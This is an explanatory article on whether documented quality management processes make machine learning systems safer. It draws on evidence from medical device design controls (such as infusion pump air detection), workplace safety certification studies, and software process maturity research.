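# Do documented quality management processes make machine learning systems safer?

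## What is a documented quality system, and how is it meant to prevent harm?

A quality management system, or quality system, is the set of written procedures, assigned responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to control how it designs, makes, checks and corrects its products. Medical device makers and aircraft software teams have used such systems for decades because their regulators require them, and many other manufacturers use them because their customers do. The EU's AI Act places a similar legal duty on providers of high-risk AI. It is much less clear whether that duty will make AI systems safer. No study appears to have measured the outcomes of a quality system at an AI developer, so most conclusions about AI have to be extrapolated from evidence on workplaces, conventional software and medical devices.

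Bos writes in *Medical Device Quality Management Systems* that a device maker's quality system is meant to ensure that the company's products are safe, perform as intended and comply with the law wherever the company sells them. A company can meet one of these goals but not another.

For any product that has to be designed, the core of the quality system is a sequence of required steps that engineers call design controls. *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains them in plain language. FDA has since replaced the rule behind that guidance but kept the steps. Its slides on the international standard that now underlies US law list them as planning, input, output, review, verification, validation, transfer and changes.

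An infusion pump, for example, pushes drugs, nutrition or other fluids into a patient at a programmed rate, but it can also push in air that gets into the tubing. A large enough bubble in a vein can block a blood vessel and cause a stroke, a heart attack or death. FDA's 2014 guidance on pumps lists several ways air gets in, including poor flushing of the line before use, a loose connector, and tubing that does not match the pump. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 adverse event reports about pumps between 2005 and 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, correcting or removing pumps already on the market. User error may explain some of the reports, but FDA concluded that many of the problems appeared to come from deficient design and engineering, which design controls are supposed to catch.

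### One requirement, step by step

If paperwork prevents harm, it does so by affecting what people do. Writing something down can force someone to make a decision they would otherwise leave vague. A blank cell in a table can reveal an omission, a second person can check a written claim, and colleagues can still consult a record after its author has left the company.

The company first writes a plan that names who does each task and who reviews it. According to FDA, schedule pressure has contributed to many design defects that injured people. The plan is meant to let managers see when a deadline is reducing the time for testing, in the hope that they will act.

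The user need comes next, in the words of the people who will live with the product. In this case, the pump must stop when air enters the line. A design input turns that need into a requirement that an engineer can build to and a tester can check. It has to specify how large a bubble, over what period, and whether the pump must stop on battery as well as mains power. This step is meant to prevent vague requirements that each engineer interprets differently. FDA's example of a vague requirement is a catheter that must "withstand repeated flexing". The better version requires that the catheter not crack when a tester coils it to a diameter of 50 mm and straightens it fifty times. To write a requirement this way, somebody must pick a number and sign for it, and a reviewer can object to the number. FDA regards design input as the most important design control, and for complex products it can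 take up to thirty percent of the project's time.

A design output is anything the designers produce to meet the requirements, such as drawings, part specifications, and source code. For the pump, these include the bubble sensor, the routine that converts its signal into a volume, and the threshold stored in the software. This stage can fail because no part of the design meets a requirement, or because knowledge of how the design works is lost. FDA describes a feeding pump that behaved erratically in the field. The manufacturer had no copy of the source code, because a contractor had delivered only a memory chip to duplicate and had then left after a dispute. Nobody could repair the software, and every known unit was destroyed in the recall. A rule requiring the company to hold its own design records, which US regulation long called the design history file, would have preserved the knowledge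 it needed.

Design review is a formal, recorded examination of the design by people with the right expertise, including at least one person who has no direct responsibility for the stage under review. It should catch errors that designers miss because they are too close to the work. One small manufacturer had shown a new device to several surgeons, who loved it. When two operating-room nurses joined the final review, the company learned that nurses would be the main users and that nobody had asked any for their opinion. The nurses disliked some of the features, and the company changed the design. Design review depends heavily on people with a different view speaking up. FDA warns that review meetings can turn into contests between designers and reviewers, and that invited clinicians often hold back from probing questions. The minutes of such a meeting look the same as those of a good one.

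Verification means checking that the product meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. In FDA's example of a building, verification checks whether there is a fire alarm within 50 metres of every point, and validation checks whether people can hear it throughout the building. To verify the pump, a technician injects bubbles of known size and records whether the motor stops. This should catch a design that departs from its own specification. To validate the pump, nurses use production units in a ward or a good imitation of one, which should catch a specification that was wrong to begin with. Using production units matters because some manufacturers used to have their best workers assemble the test units, which hid problems that the ordinary production line would later create.

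It is easy to forget a condition of use when planning tests. FDA's *Eitan Medical Ltd Recalls Sapphire Infusion Pumps for Failure to Detect Air* describes a September 2023 warning from Eitan Medical to hospitals that its Sapphire pumps might fail to detect air in the line when running one software version on battery power. There were no reports of injury. Tests run only on mains power would miss this fault, but if the test plan has to list every condition of use, a reviewer has a chance to notice that battery power was left out.

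Traceability is the name for recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the design, the code or data, and the tests that answer it. Engineers usually keep the links in a table. For the pump, four rows might look like this, with A, B and C standing for limits that the maker must choose and justify:

| Hazard | Requirement (input) | Design element (output) | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
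| One large bubble reaches the patient | Pump stops and alarms at any bubble over A ml | Bubble sensor; volume routine | Inject bubbles just under and just over A ml, at slowest and fastest flow | Nurses run infusions with the ward's own tubing and fluids |
| Many small bubbles add up | Pump stops when total air in any hour passes B ml | Running-total counter | Feed a long string of bubbles, each under A ml | Day-long infusions with bag changes |
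| Detector fails on battery | Both air limits hold on mains and battery, at any charge | Sensor power supply; battery software | Repeat both bubble tests down to the lowest charge | Staff move an unplugged pump between wards |
| Nobody notices the alarm | Alarm reaches C decibels at one metre and infusion stays stopped | Speaker; display; alarm priorities | Measure loudness; try to restart during the alarm | Nurses respond in a noisy simulated ward |

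The table is useful because its gaps show which requirements have been missed. University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012), an unfinished academic specification for a generic pain-relief pump, contains such an omission. At the patient level, it limits both the size of any single air bubble and the cumulative amount of air over time. The air requirements for the whole pump and for its software cover only bubbles above a certain size, so a programmer who followed the software requirements faithfully would build a pump that lets any number of small bubbles through. The traceability chapter is a one-sentence placeholder. A completed table would have had nothing in the software column for cumulative air. The draft harmed nobody, but the table is meant to catch omissions of this kind.

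FDA also suggests reading the table in reverse, starting from each design feature and asking which requirement it serves, because a feature with no requirement often points to an unwritten assumption.

Change control requires someone to assess, test, approve and record a change before release. It is meant to prevent small fixes from causing large side effects. FDA describes a ventilator whose valve stuck when moisture collected in the breathing circuit. The manufacturer made the valve's disc slightly heavier and, since the change was minor, tested it very little. In production the heavier disc began to pull the valve cage apart, a more serious fault than the sticking, and a safety recall followed. A change form with a box for effects on other parts would at least have prompted someone to consider them.

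Software makes this worse because it is so easy to change. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), FDA reported that it had analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the product first shipped. Most of this period came before the US design-control rule took effect in June 1997, so the figures show where defects come from but don't measure how well change control prevents them.

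The last two steps are design transfer and corrective action. Design transfer ensures that the factory builds and loads exactly the version that passed its tests. Corrective action means finding the cause of a failure in the field, fixing it and confirming that it does not recur. It is meant to prevent patches that treat a symptom and leave the cause in place. Eitan's case shows how good records help at this stage. The company traced the fault to one software version, stopped offering it, and told hospitals to keep the pumps on mains power with an air filter while it prepared an update.

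In September 2024, Zyno Medical, another pump maker, told customers to stop using its Z-800 pumps because a defect in the air-detection algorithm could let a 1.0 ml bubble through to the patient. FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* notice records two injuries. In May 2025, Zyno recalled certain pumps of the same family. According to FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* notice for that event, the company had released them with incorrect software versions that had not gone through the required verification and validation, which put air detection, alarm volume and protection against reverse flow at risk. Zyno had reported no serious injuries or deaths. FDA does not link the two recalls, so the 2025 error should not be assumed to be a failed repair of the 2024 defect. In the 2025 case, the requirement to test was already in force, but Zyno did not carry it out before shipping the pumps.

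### The standards, and what a certificate covers

ISO 9001, published by the International Organization for Standardization, is the general standard for quality systems, and any kind of organisation can follow it, from a bakery to a car-parts maker. Organisations that adopt it must define their processes, put people in charge of them, check that products meet customer and legal requirements, and correct what goes wrong. Its aims are consistency and satisfied customers, and it sets no safety level for any product.

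ISO 13485 is the quality management standard for medical devices, and it ties the quality system to regulation and risk. Bos explains that the 2016 edition increased the demands on design and development, suppliers, process validation and complaint handling. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) highlight document control, traceability, change control and the validation of inspection software among the standard's requirements for a device factory.

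Since 2 February 2026, the US device rule has incorporated ISO 13485:2016 by reference, with some additions to fit American law. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) treats the old and new requirements as substantially similar. One difference is that FDA inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule shielded from them.

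Certification is an outside body's statement, after an audit, that an organisation's system meets a standard. An auditor at a pump maker reads procedures, samples records and interviews staff, but does not usually test a pump by injecting bubbles into it. FDA neither requires nor issues ISO 13485 certificates, and holding one does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. Third-party auditors visit every year on a three-year plan and assess conformance to a standard, while FDA schedules its inspections by risk and assesses compliance with the law. Neither visit is a test of the product, though both may reveal that tests are missing.

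The same distinction applies to evidence. Process evidence, such as records of reviews and approvals, is about how a product was made. Product evidence, such as bubble tests, clinical studies and reports from the field, is about how the product behaves. Process evidence is easy to collect, but it can record checks that never happened. Under the 1997 guidance, for instance, a manufacturer may treat reviewers' signatures on a design document as the record that they verified it, and the file would be identical if they had signed without looking.

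Software still offers a serious argument for documented quality systems. FDA points out that a developer cannot test forever and that even short programs branch in ways that can hide a defect until long after release, so testing alone usually cannot establish that software is fit for use. If tests cover only a small part of what a program can do, it helps to know that competent people wrote clear requirements and inspected the code. But the records help only if they accurately reflect that work, which can be partly checked by comparing them with evidence of how the product performs. For infusion pumps, FDA recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim about the pump with reasoning and evidence, and its reviewers compare those arguments with data from pumps already in use. Even if a manufacturer has complete, signed records supporting its claim that an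 air detector works, field reports of undetected air would count against that claim.

### Learned behaviour, and what safety means

In a conventional pump, an engineer writes the rule that decides what counts as a bubble, whereas a machine learning system derives its rule from data. Developers first gather the data, such as thousands of sensor recordings that technicians have labelled "bubble" or "no bubble". In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs match the labels more closely. In evaluation, the developers run the model on recordings kept out of training and count the misses and false alarms. If the results are good enough, they release the model. They may later retrain it on fresh data, which can change how it behaves on old cases as well as new ones. Zanon Diaz and colleagues write that machine learning appeals to factories that inspect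 implants because a model can learn from labelled images a judgement that human inspectors make readily but find difficult to write down as explicit criteria. Their analysis covers only models that stay fixed after release, and they expect any retraining to trigger a full revalidation.

For both the pump and an AI system, safety means avoiding harm. For the pump, that means fewer patients with air in their veins. The harms from an AI system are more varied, from a missed tumour to a deleted database, and harder to list in advance. Conformity means agreement with a document, so a product can conform and still be unsafe if the document is wrong or incomplete. A pump whose written limit allows too much air for a newborn will pass every test in the table above and can still injure the child. Conversely, a well-designed pump with half its file missing may never hurt anyone, although the next engineer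 to change it will have to work without the missing information.

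## Do organisations have fewer accidents after adopting a certified management system?

Workplace safety is one of the few areas where researchers can check whether a certified system reduces harm. Workplace safety standards rely on much the same processes as ISO 9001 and ISO 13485. Adoption of these workplace standards is mostly voluntary, so researchers can compare certified firms with uncertified ones.

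Much of the research concerns OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard that a group of certifying bodies published in 1999. ISO 45001, a very similar standard, has since replaced it. To be certified, a firm must identify its hazards, assess the risks, set up controls and measure how well they work. It does not have to reach any particular injury rate, so a dangerous factory with a functioning management system can still pass the audit.

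### Careful firms and their certificates

Comparing certified and uncertified firms can mislead because careful firms may be more likely to apply for certification, which is called a selection effect. Suppose 200 factories employ 100 workers each, and half of the factories are certified. Factories with careful managers have six injuries a year, and the others have eleven. If 80 of the certified factories have careful managers but only 20 of the uncertified ones do, the certified factories average 7.0 injuries a year (80 × 6 plus 20 × 11, divided by 100) and the uncertified ones average 10.0. The certified factories have 30% fewer injuries even though certification prevented none.

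One remedy is matching, in which a researcher pairs each certified factory with a similar uncertified one. If the researcher can tell which managers are careful and matches on that, the gap disappears, because careful factories have six injuries with or without a certificate and the others have eleven. But carefulness is hard to observe, so researchers usually have to match on traits like industry, size and past injuries. If these don't reveal how careful the managers are, some of the false 30% remains. When there are many traits, researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a site with those traits would seek a certificate, and pair sites with similar scores.

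Another remedy is to look at changes over time. Suppose that injuries are falling by 10% everywhere, perhaps because machines are getting safer.

| Factories | Injuries before | Injuries after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | 10.0 | 9.0 | −10% |
| Certified, if the certificate does nothing | 7.0 | 6.3 | −10% |
| Certified, if the certificate prevents a fifth of injuries | 7.0 | 5.0 | −28% |

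If certification has no effect and injuries fall by 10% at certified and uncertified factories alike, a researcher who looks only at the certified ones will wrongly attribute the fall to certification. The difference-in-differences method avoids this mistake by comparing the changes in the two groups. The groups can start with different injury levels, but the method requires that injuries would have changed at the same rate in both if nobody had been certified.

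That assumption can fail. If a new director replaces the old presses and applies for a certificate in the same year, injuries will fall because of the new presses, but the method will attribute the drop to the certificate.

### What the injury records show

The strongest evidence comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with official injury data on individual workplaces. Sites that went on to adopt OHSAS 18001 already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites, a clear selection effect. Using propensity score matching and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification itself reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

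Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, described an earlier version of the study on *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast from LRQA, which sells certification. Ten certification bodies gave the researchers the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certifications. The injury data came from an annual survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces, which private employers must answer by law. Each additional injury or illness case lowered the odds that a site would adopt the standard within two years by 21%, and each case severe enough to involve lost time lowered them by 36%. The estimates for the most severe cases after certification were imprecise.

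The survey goes to a sample of workplaces each year, so it does not follow every certified site. *Prioritizing people*, by BSI, another certifier, puts the number of certified sites in the analysis at roughly 300. BSI's claim that the research could "conclusively prove" that such a standard is beneficial is too strong, because the researchers did not assign certificates at random, and matching cannot rule out a change in management that brought both the certificate and the improvement. Still, they measured the selection effect directly and then compared changes at similar sites, which is about as much as anyone can do without an experiment.

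Selection can also favour firms with worse safety records. Cottam mentions two Spanish studies in which firms seeking certification had higher incident rates than firms that weren't. A firm that applies after a bad year will probably do better the next year anyway, since the bad year was partly bad luck. A simple before-and-after comparison would make certification look more effective than it is.

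Firms might also seek certification only to impress customers. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, reasoned that only sales would then rise after certification. At 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets, they found gains in safety, labour productivity and profitability as well as sales. The gains were larger at firms with more complex operations and less slack between steps. These results are hard to explain if firms wanted only to impress customers, although company-wide figures can include uncertified sites.

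A much smaller study, Ghahramani and Summala's *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (2017), did not detect an effect of certification across six manufacturers in the Iranian province of West Azerbaijan between 1999 and 2009. Three of the firms obtained the certificate and three did not, and together they recorded 998 injuries that led to lost working time. At one certified firm, the average annual rate fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards. At the other two it hardly changed, from 4.1 to 3.8 and from 3.1 to 3.2.

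Even the one success is doubtful, because that firm's rate had already fallen from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it was certified. Preparing for the audit may explain some of the fall, but the rate had been dropping every year since the records began.

The failure to find an effect is not strong evidence either, because the 95% confidence interval around the pooled estimate runs from a cut in injuries of almost four-fifths to a more than sixfold increase. The American estimate of 20% lies well inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The American study is much better evidence about the average effect, because it covers far more sites and matches each with a similar one. The Iranian study is a reminder that a firm can hold a certificate for years and see no improvement.

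Fewer studies have examined ISO 45001. *The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared 652 certified Korean manufacturing workplaces with 652 uncertified ones matched on size, whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean safety certificate. The certified workplaces scored a little higher on management commitment (4.36 out of 5, against 4.18) and on worker participation. They also averaged about a quarter fewer injuries (0.24 against 0.33), but the difference was not significant and could be due to chance, because most of the workplaces had under 50 employees and few injuries. Joo and Baek had data from only one survey, so they could not compare changes over time. They suggest that some firms adopt the standard mainly as a symbol.

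Canadian researchers have studied programmes that reward firms for passing a safety audit, for example with lower insurance premiums. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that firms in British Columbia and Alberta with a Certificate of Recognition (COR) reduced lost-time injuries by 12 to 14% more than other firms. The result held when the researchers matched firms on size, subsector and premium rate. They found no such effect for injuries that did not lead to lost working time, or among Alberta employers with ten or fewer staff. McLeod, who led the research, concluded from the Alberta data that the audits were good at identifying safer firms, but warned against inferring that certification itself had reduced the risk.

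Ontario's newer programme pays firms rebates as they complete safety topics and doesn't require them to finish the whole system. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, paired 1,680 participating firms with similar firms that never joined, and followed them for up to four years. Participation had no significant effect on lost-time claims overall. When COVID-19 claims were excluded, injury rates fell by 9% in the first group to enrol and 11% in the second, relative to the comparison firms. The first group's reduction reached 15% in the fourth year. The reduction was largest in manufacturing, at 19%, and the researchers detected none in construction or healthcare.

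Lost-time injuries are an imperfect measure, however, because the number can also fall when employers bring injured people back on light duties. Sivaraj and colleagues suspect that this may account for part of the improvement in Ontario, and earlier research in Alberta raised the same concern. It is less of a problem for the American result, because Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that restricted-duty cases fell by 24%. If certified sites had simply moved injured workers onto restricted duties, those cases should have risen.

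Reviews of the wider literature have found mixed results. According to Ghahramani and Summala, a systematic review by Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005), *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, found few studies showing positive effects on injury rates. A more recent review, *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, found almost as many studies of safety management standards with neutral results as with positive ones. Counting studies this way can mislead, because it gives a comparison of six firms the same weight as one based on national injury records.

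### Whether the system targets the harm

ISO 9001 contains little about worker safety. In California, injury rates declined slightly at employers that adopted it, but their total injury costs did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, which covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, reports a similarly small association. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% decline in its injury rate, so a country that doubled its certificates would have an injury rate a little under 3% lower. National figures cannot show whether injuries fell at the certified firms, and countries that gain certificates may be changing in other ways that affect injuries.

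We can expect a quality standard such as ISO 9001 to prevent some accidents, because a firm that fixes a badly maintained press to stop it spoiling parts also makes it less likely to crush a worker's fingers. But much of what hurts people has no effect on the product. A worker can remove a guard from the press to work faster and still turn out perfect parts. An ISO 9001 auditor who samples the inspection records would find nothing wrong, whereas OHSAS 18001 requires the firm to list the press as a hazard and check that the guard is in place. This difference in requirements probably explains much of the gap between a 20% fall and a slight one, although the studies used different firms and methods, and nobody has tested the two standards side by side.

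The Canadian audit scores fit this explanation. Among construction firms in British Columbia, those scoring 96 to 100% had lower injury rates than those that just reached the 80% pass mark. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference, most notably hazard assessment and control, and incident investigation and reporting. Safer firms may do these things better, so the scores do not prove that improving them would prevent injuries. But they suggest that some parts of a management system are much more closely linked to injury rates than others.

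### When the law requires a plan

The studies so far mostly concern firms that chose to take part. Governments can also require firms to manage a risk without telling them how. Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such rules and programmes management-based strategies. One of their examples is Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but doesn't prescribe a particular technology or level of performance. A legal duty to run a quality system works similarly.

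In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to review their own production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The rules applied to plants because of their location, not because their managers cared about pollution, which removes much of the selection problem. A comparison of just over 31,000 manufacturing plants found that the rules had a measurable environmental benefit. However, the states chose to adopt the rules, and may have been tightening other controls at the same time.

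*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compares types of state programme. Programmes that made pollution prevention cheaper led to significant reductions in toxic releases. Programmes that helped regulators monitor plants could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could verify the reports. An increase in reported releases might only mean that plants were reporting more honestly.

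### Injuries that nobody records

Injury data have the same weakness. Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, told Congress that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates its survey captures only 40 to 70% of cases. Viswanathan and colleagues used this survey.

Unrecorded injuries distort a before-and-after comparison when certification changes the share of injuries a site records. If every site records half of its injuries both before and after, a true fall of 20% still appears as 20%. But suppose a site has ten injuries a year and records seven. After certification it still has ten injuries, and its staff now worry about spoiling the safety record and report only 5.6 on average. Recorded injuries have fallen by 20%, although the site is no safer. Ghahramani and Summala raise this possibility for the Iranian firms, where departments may have deliberately left injuries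 unregistered after certification.

Better recording can hide a real improvement in the same way. If a site goes from ten injuries to eight but starts recording five-eighths of them instead of half, its records will show five injuries in both years. Such a change in recording is quite plausible, since a safety system is supposed to make people report incidents. Nobody knows which of these distortions was larger at the American sites, so the true effect there could be above or below 20%.

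An employer's own injury log would not settle whether accidents fell after certification, because it omits any injuries that went unrecorded. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that OSHA require its inspectors to interview workers whenever they audit injury records.

### From workers to users

None of this research measures whether a quality system makes products safer. The ISO 9001 studies counted injuries among the people who made the goods, not the people who used them, and OHSAS 18001 does not cover the risk that a product harms its users. A factory can have no worker injuries and still make an infusion pump that lets air into patients' veins.

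Corrective action also depends on somebody discovering the failure, and employers often find out about workplace injuries more readily than manufacturers find out about harm from their products. An injured worker is on the premises, and the accident can raise the firm's insurance premium. A pump maker depends on hospitals to notice a fault and report it. The developer of a machine learning system may be even less likely to hear about a failure, since a person whose application a model wrongly rejects may never find out that a model was involved.

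People have long known how to prevent many workplace accidents, for example by guarding a press or stopping someone falling from a roof, and a management system mainly makes sure that the firm takes these precautions. Many failures of machine learning systems have no known fix, so a procedure cannot make a team apply one. Sivaraj and colleagues suggest that manufacturers gained more from management systems than construction firms did because manufacturers tend to be larger, with more stable working conditions and more resources. A company that retrains its models and changes its tools every few weeks may have more in common with the construction firms, so it may benefit less.

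Finally, the evidence is mostly about ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count, and is much weaker for rare disasters. The American estimates were imprecise even for the most severe individual cases, and Ghahramani and Summala cite a large explosion at an Esso plant that had a safety management system. A quality system that prevents a fifth of everyday injuries may not prevent a fifth of catastrophes.

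## Do disciplined software processes produce fewer dangerous defects?

Research on whether management systems protect a product's users has mostly counted software defects, which are flaws in a program's specification, design or code that make it do the wrong thing. Defects are much easier to count than harm, but a misspelt label and a frozen screen each count as one defect, so a low count is only weak evidence that a program is safe.

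### The five levels of the Capability Maturity Model

Much of this research relies on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, created it to rate how well an organisation controls its software work. Assessors place the organisation on one of five levels, and each level adds practices to those below it. The last column of the table shows what might happen at each level if an engineer made a mistake while designing an infusion pump's air alarm.

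| Level | What the organisation does | What happens to the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1, initial | Each team works in its own way | Somebody may notice it, depending on who is on the team |
| 2, repeatable | Projects plan their work and control versions consistently | The team can at least tell which versions contain it |
| 3, defined | Written standards, training and peer review apply to everyone | A colleague reads the design and has a chance to find it |
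| 4, managed | Teams measure their processes and the quality of the results | Managers know that reviews catch, say, 75 of every 100 design mistakes |
| 5, optimising | Teams trace recurring mistakes to their causes and change the process | The team learns that many mistakes come from mixed-up units and changes its design template |

In 2002 the Institute replaced the model with CMMI, which also has five levels. A rating covers many practices at once, from peer review to boards that approve changes, so researchers who compare levels cannot tell which practice made the difference.

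### Severe defects at one company

The most detailed evidence on severe defects comes from a large information technology company that spent twenty years building an inventory management system for a single customer. The system grew to 7.7 million lines of code, and the company rose from level 1 to level 5 while building it. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) analysed 7,545 defects from the project. Testers found 6,190 before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects).

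The developer and the customer graded each defect together. Harter and colleagues counted a defect as severe if it crashed the program or made a function fail, and as minor if it was inconvenient or cosmetic. A severe defect might cause an inventory system to lose track of spare parts but is unlikely to injure anyone, so severity here is only a proxy for danger.

They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a defect was to be severe, given the CMM level and the project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. The percentages below are the model's estimates rather than raw counts. "Large" and "small" mean half a standard deviation above and below the average, and likewise for the other pairs, so the table does not compare extremes.

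| Kind of project | Severe share of development defects, level 1 | Same, level 5 | Severe share of production defects, level 1 | Same, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% | 81.2% | 20.0% |
| Small | 58.1% | 61.3% | 78.7% | 33.2% |
| Complex | 65.8% | 45.4% | 83.0% | 17.4% |
| Simple | 61.3% | 60.2% | 76.7% | 36.9% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% | 77.8% | 23.6% |
| Unclear requirements | 63.2% | 59.0% | 82.0% | 28.9% |

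Before release, the higher levels helped with large, complex and clearly specified projects but made almost no difference to small or simple ones. This is plausible because three people writing a short report generator can coordinate by talking, while a team producing hundreds of thousands of lines of code needs some way to make sure the parts fit together.

These figures are shares, though, which can mislead because the severe share can rise even when the number of severe defects falls. Harter and colleagues mention a programme at Hewlett-Packard that aimed to cut defects tenfold. After nine years, the density of defects had fallen by a factor of 6, but critical and serious ones had fallen by a factor of only 2.5. If the company had started with 1,000 defects, 300 of them severe, it would have ended with about 167, 120 of them severe. The severe share would have risen from 30% to 72%.

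The opposite error is also possible. If a more disciplined company starts logging every cosmetic flaw, the share of its defects that are severe will fall even if it prevents no crashes. Injury records have the same problem. Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which total defect rates also fell as CMM levels rose. If that happened in their data too, severe defects fell by a larger percentage than total defects.

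The evidence for production defects is fairly strong. For an average project, the share of production defects that were severe fell from 80% at CMM level 1 to 26% at level 5, and the relationship was visible in the raw data. The evidence for development defects is weaker. In the raw data, CMM level had practically no correlation with whether a development defect was severe. After the researchers adjusted for size, complexity and clarity, the effect was still not significant at the usual threshold. It became significant only when they let the effect of CMM level vary with those three traits, and then only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed one.

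The company moved up the levels over two decades, so anything else that improved during that time could have contributed. Harter and colleagues found no significant effect from team experience, team size or staff turnover, and the company used the same programming language throughout. But the study had no comparison company that stayed at level 1, and this company reached level 5 only in the final years. Half of the development defects came from projects at level 2 or below.

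The result on requirements matters most for machine learning. Before each project started, the developer and the customer rated its requirements from 1 (the programmers were also the users) to 5 (the requirements were ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly). The share of development defects that were severe fell from 64% to 46.6% when requirements were clear, but by only about four percentage points when they were unclear. Careful reviews and version control help a team build what the specification describes, but they are much less useful when the specification is unclear. A requirement that a chatbot should "answer medical questions helpfully and safely" would probably rate a 4 or 5.

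Among defects found after release, the severe share fell steeply at higher process levels whether or not the requirements were clear, and the difference between the two cases was not significant. Harter and colleagues suggest that quality built in early carries through to later stages and may outweigh the effect of unclear requirements. When requirements were unclear, the benefit of process was much smaller during testing, but the study did not detect a smaller benefit for users.

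### Defect counts at Motorola, and programmers in class

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects in Motorola's Government Electronics Division. Projects at maturity level 2 had 890 defects per million lines of code (converted to the equivalent in assembly language). The rate was 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5, about a seventh of the rate at level 2.

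Motorola counted a problem as a defect only if engineers didn't catch it in the stage where they introduced it. A design mistake counted if it surfaced during coding, but not if a reviewer caught it during design. The figures therefore reflect both how many mistakes engineers made and how quickly they caught them. This is sensible to measure because late repairs cost more, but it doesn't measure how many defects reached customers.

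Motorola's measure also shows what level 4 adds in practice to level 3, where the company would know only that peer reviews had taken place. If engineers introduce 100 problems during detailed design and peer review catches 75 before coding begins, the team has contained 75% of its design problems. Motorola's threshold was 85%, so this team would have to work out why its reviews were missing so many and change them.

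The CMM may not account for the whole factor of two. Diaz and Sligo also credit other programmes at Motorola, including its Six Sigma quality drive. Each project assessed its own level every quarter by scoring itself from 1 to 10 on each group of practices, and anything under 7 counted as a weakness. A team that scored itself generously could therefore reach a high level, although outside assessors placed the division as a whole at level 4 in 1995.

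Many of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for this by counting only the share of the code that each project had completed, but some defects in early code appear only in late testing. The division focused on new projects and wanted them all to start at level 5. If the level 5 projects were younger than the rest, their defects had less time to surface, and the comparison makes these projects look better than they were.

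Diaz and Sligo estimated that a typical project would save about $611,000 in rework by moving from level 2 to level 5, for an investment of about $90,000. The investment covers the staff who ran the improvement programme and the meetings it required, but apparently not the hours engineers spent reading one another's work. Productivity was about a fifth lower at level 3 than at level 2, which Diaz and Sligo put down to staff having to absorb too many new procedures at once, but by level 5 it was 2.8 times as high as at level 2.

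Neither company could separate the effects of better procedures and better engineers. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) came closer by using data on individual programmers, partly from a course in which they wrote a series of programs while adopting more disciplined methods. The best quarter improved their quality by a factor of more than two, and the weakest quarter by a factor of more than four. Years of experience and choice of programming language made no significant difference.

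The course also has problems as evidence. People get better at exercises with practice, and someone who landed in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck would probably have improved anyway. Small programs written in class pose few of the coordination problems that seem to have mattered most at the inventory company. Still, the gains did not come only from strong programmers.

Paulk also found that programmers can follow a procedure consistently and still do it badly. For example, a team may review all of its code but read it faster than the recommended rate and so catch fewer defects. An assessor who checks only whether a review took place will not notice that the team read too fast.

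### What traceability links do

Traceability is one of the few parts of a quality system that researchers have tested on its own. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, gave 71 people real maintenance tasks on two existing programs. Participants did half the tasks with links between requirements and code and half without them.

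Antony's *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software* describes the set-up in more detail. Antony works for a company that sells traceability tools, but his figures match the published results. Participants worked on eight tasks, some taken from real bug reports, in two programs, a project scheduler and a medical records system. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking on one opened the relevant file and highlighted the relevant code. Participants completed 461 tasks in total. Participants without links took 889 seconds per task on average and got 50% right, while those with links took 678 seconds, 24% less, and got 74% right. The headline figure of "50% more correct solutions" comes from this rise from 50% to 74%.

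The researchers controlled who had links and when, so the links almost certainly caused the improvement. Without links, a developer who has to change how a program handles prescriptions spends much of the time finding the code that does it, and can easily miss one of the places. Links lead the developer directly to that code.

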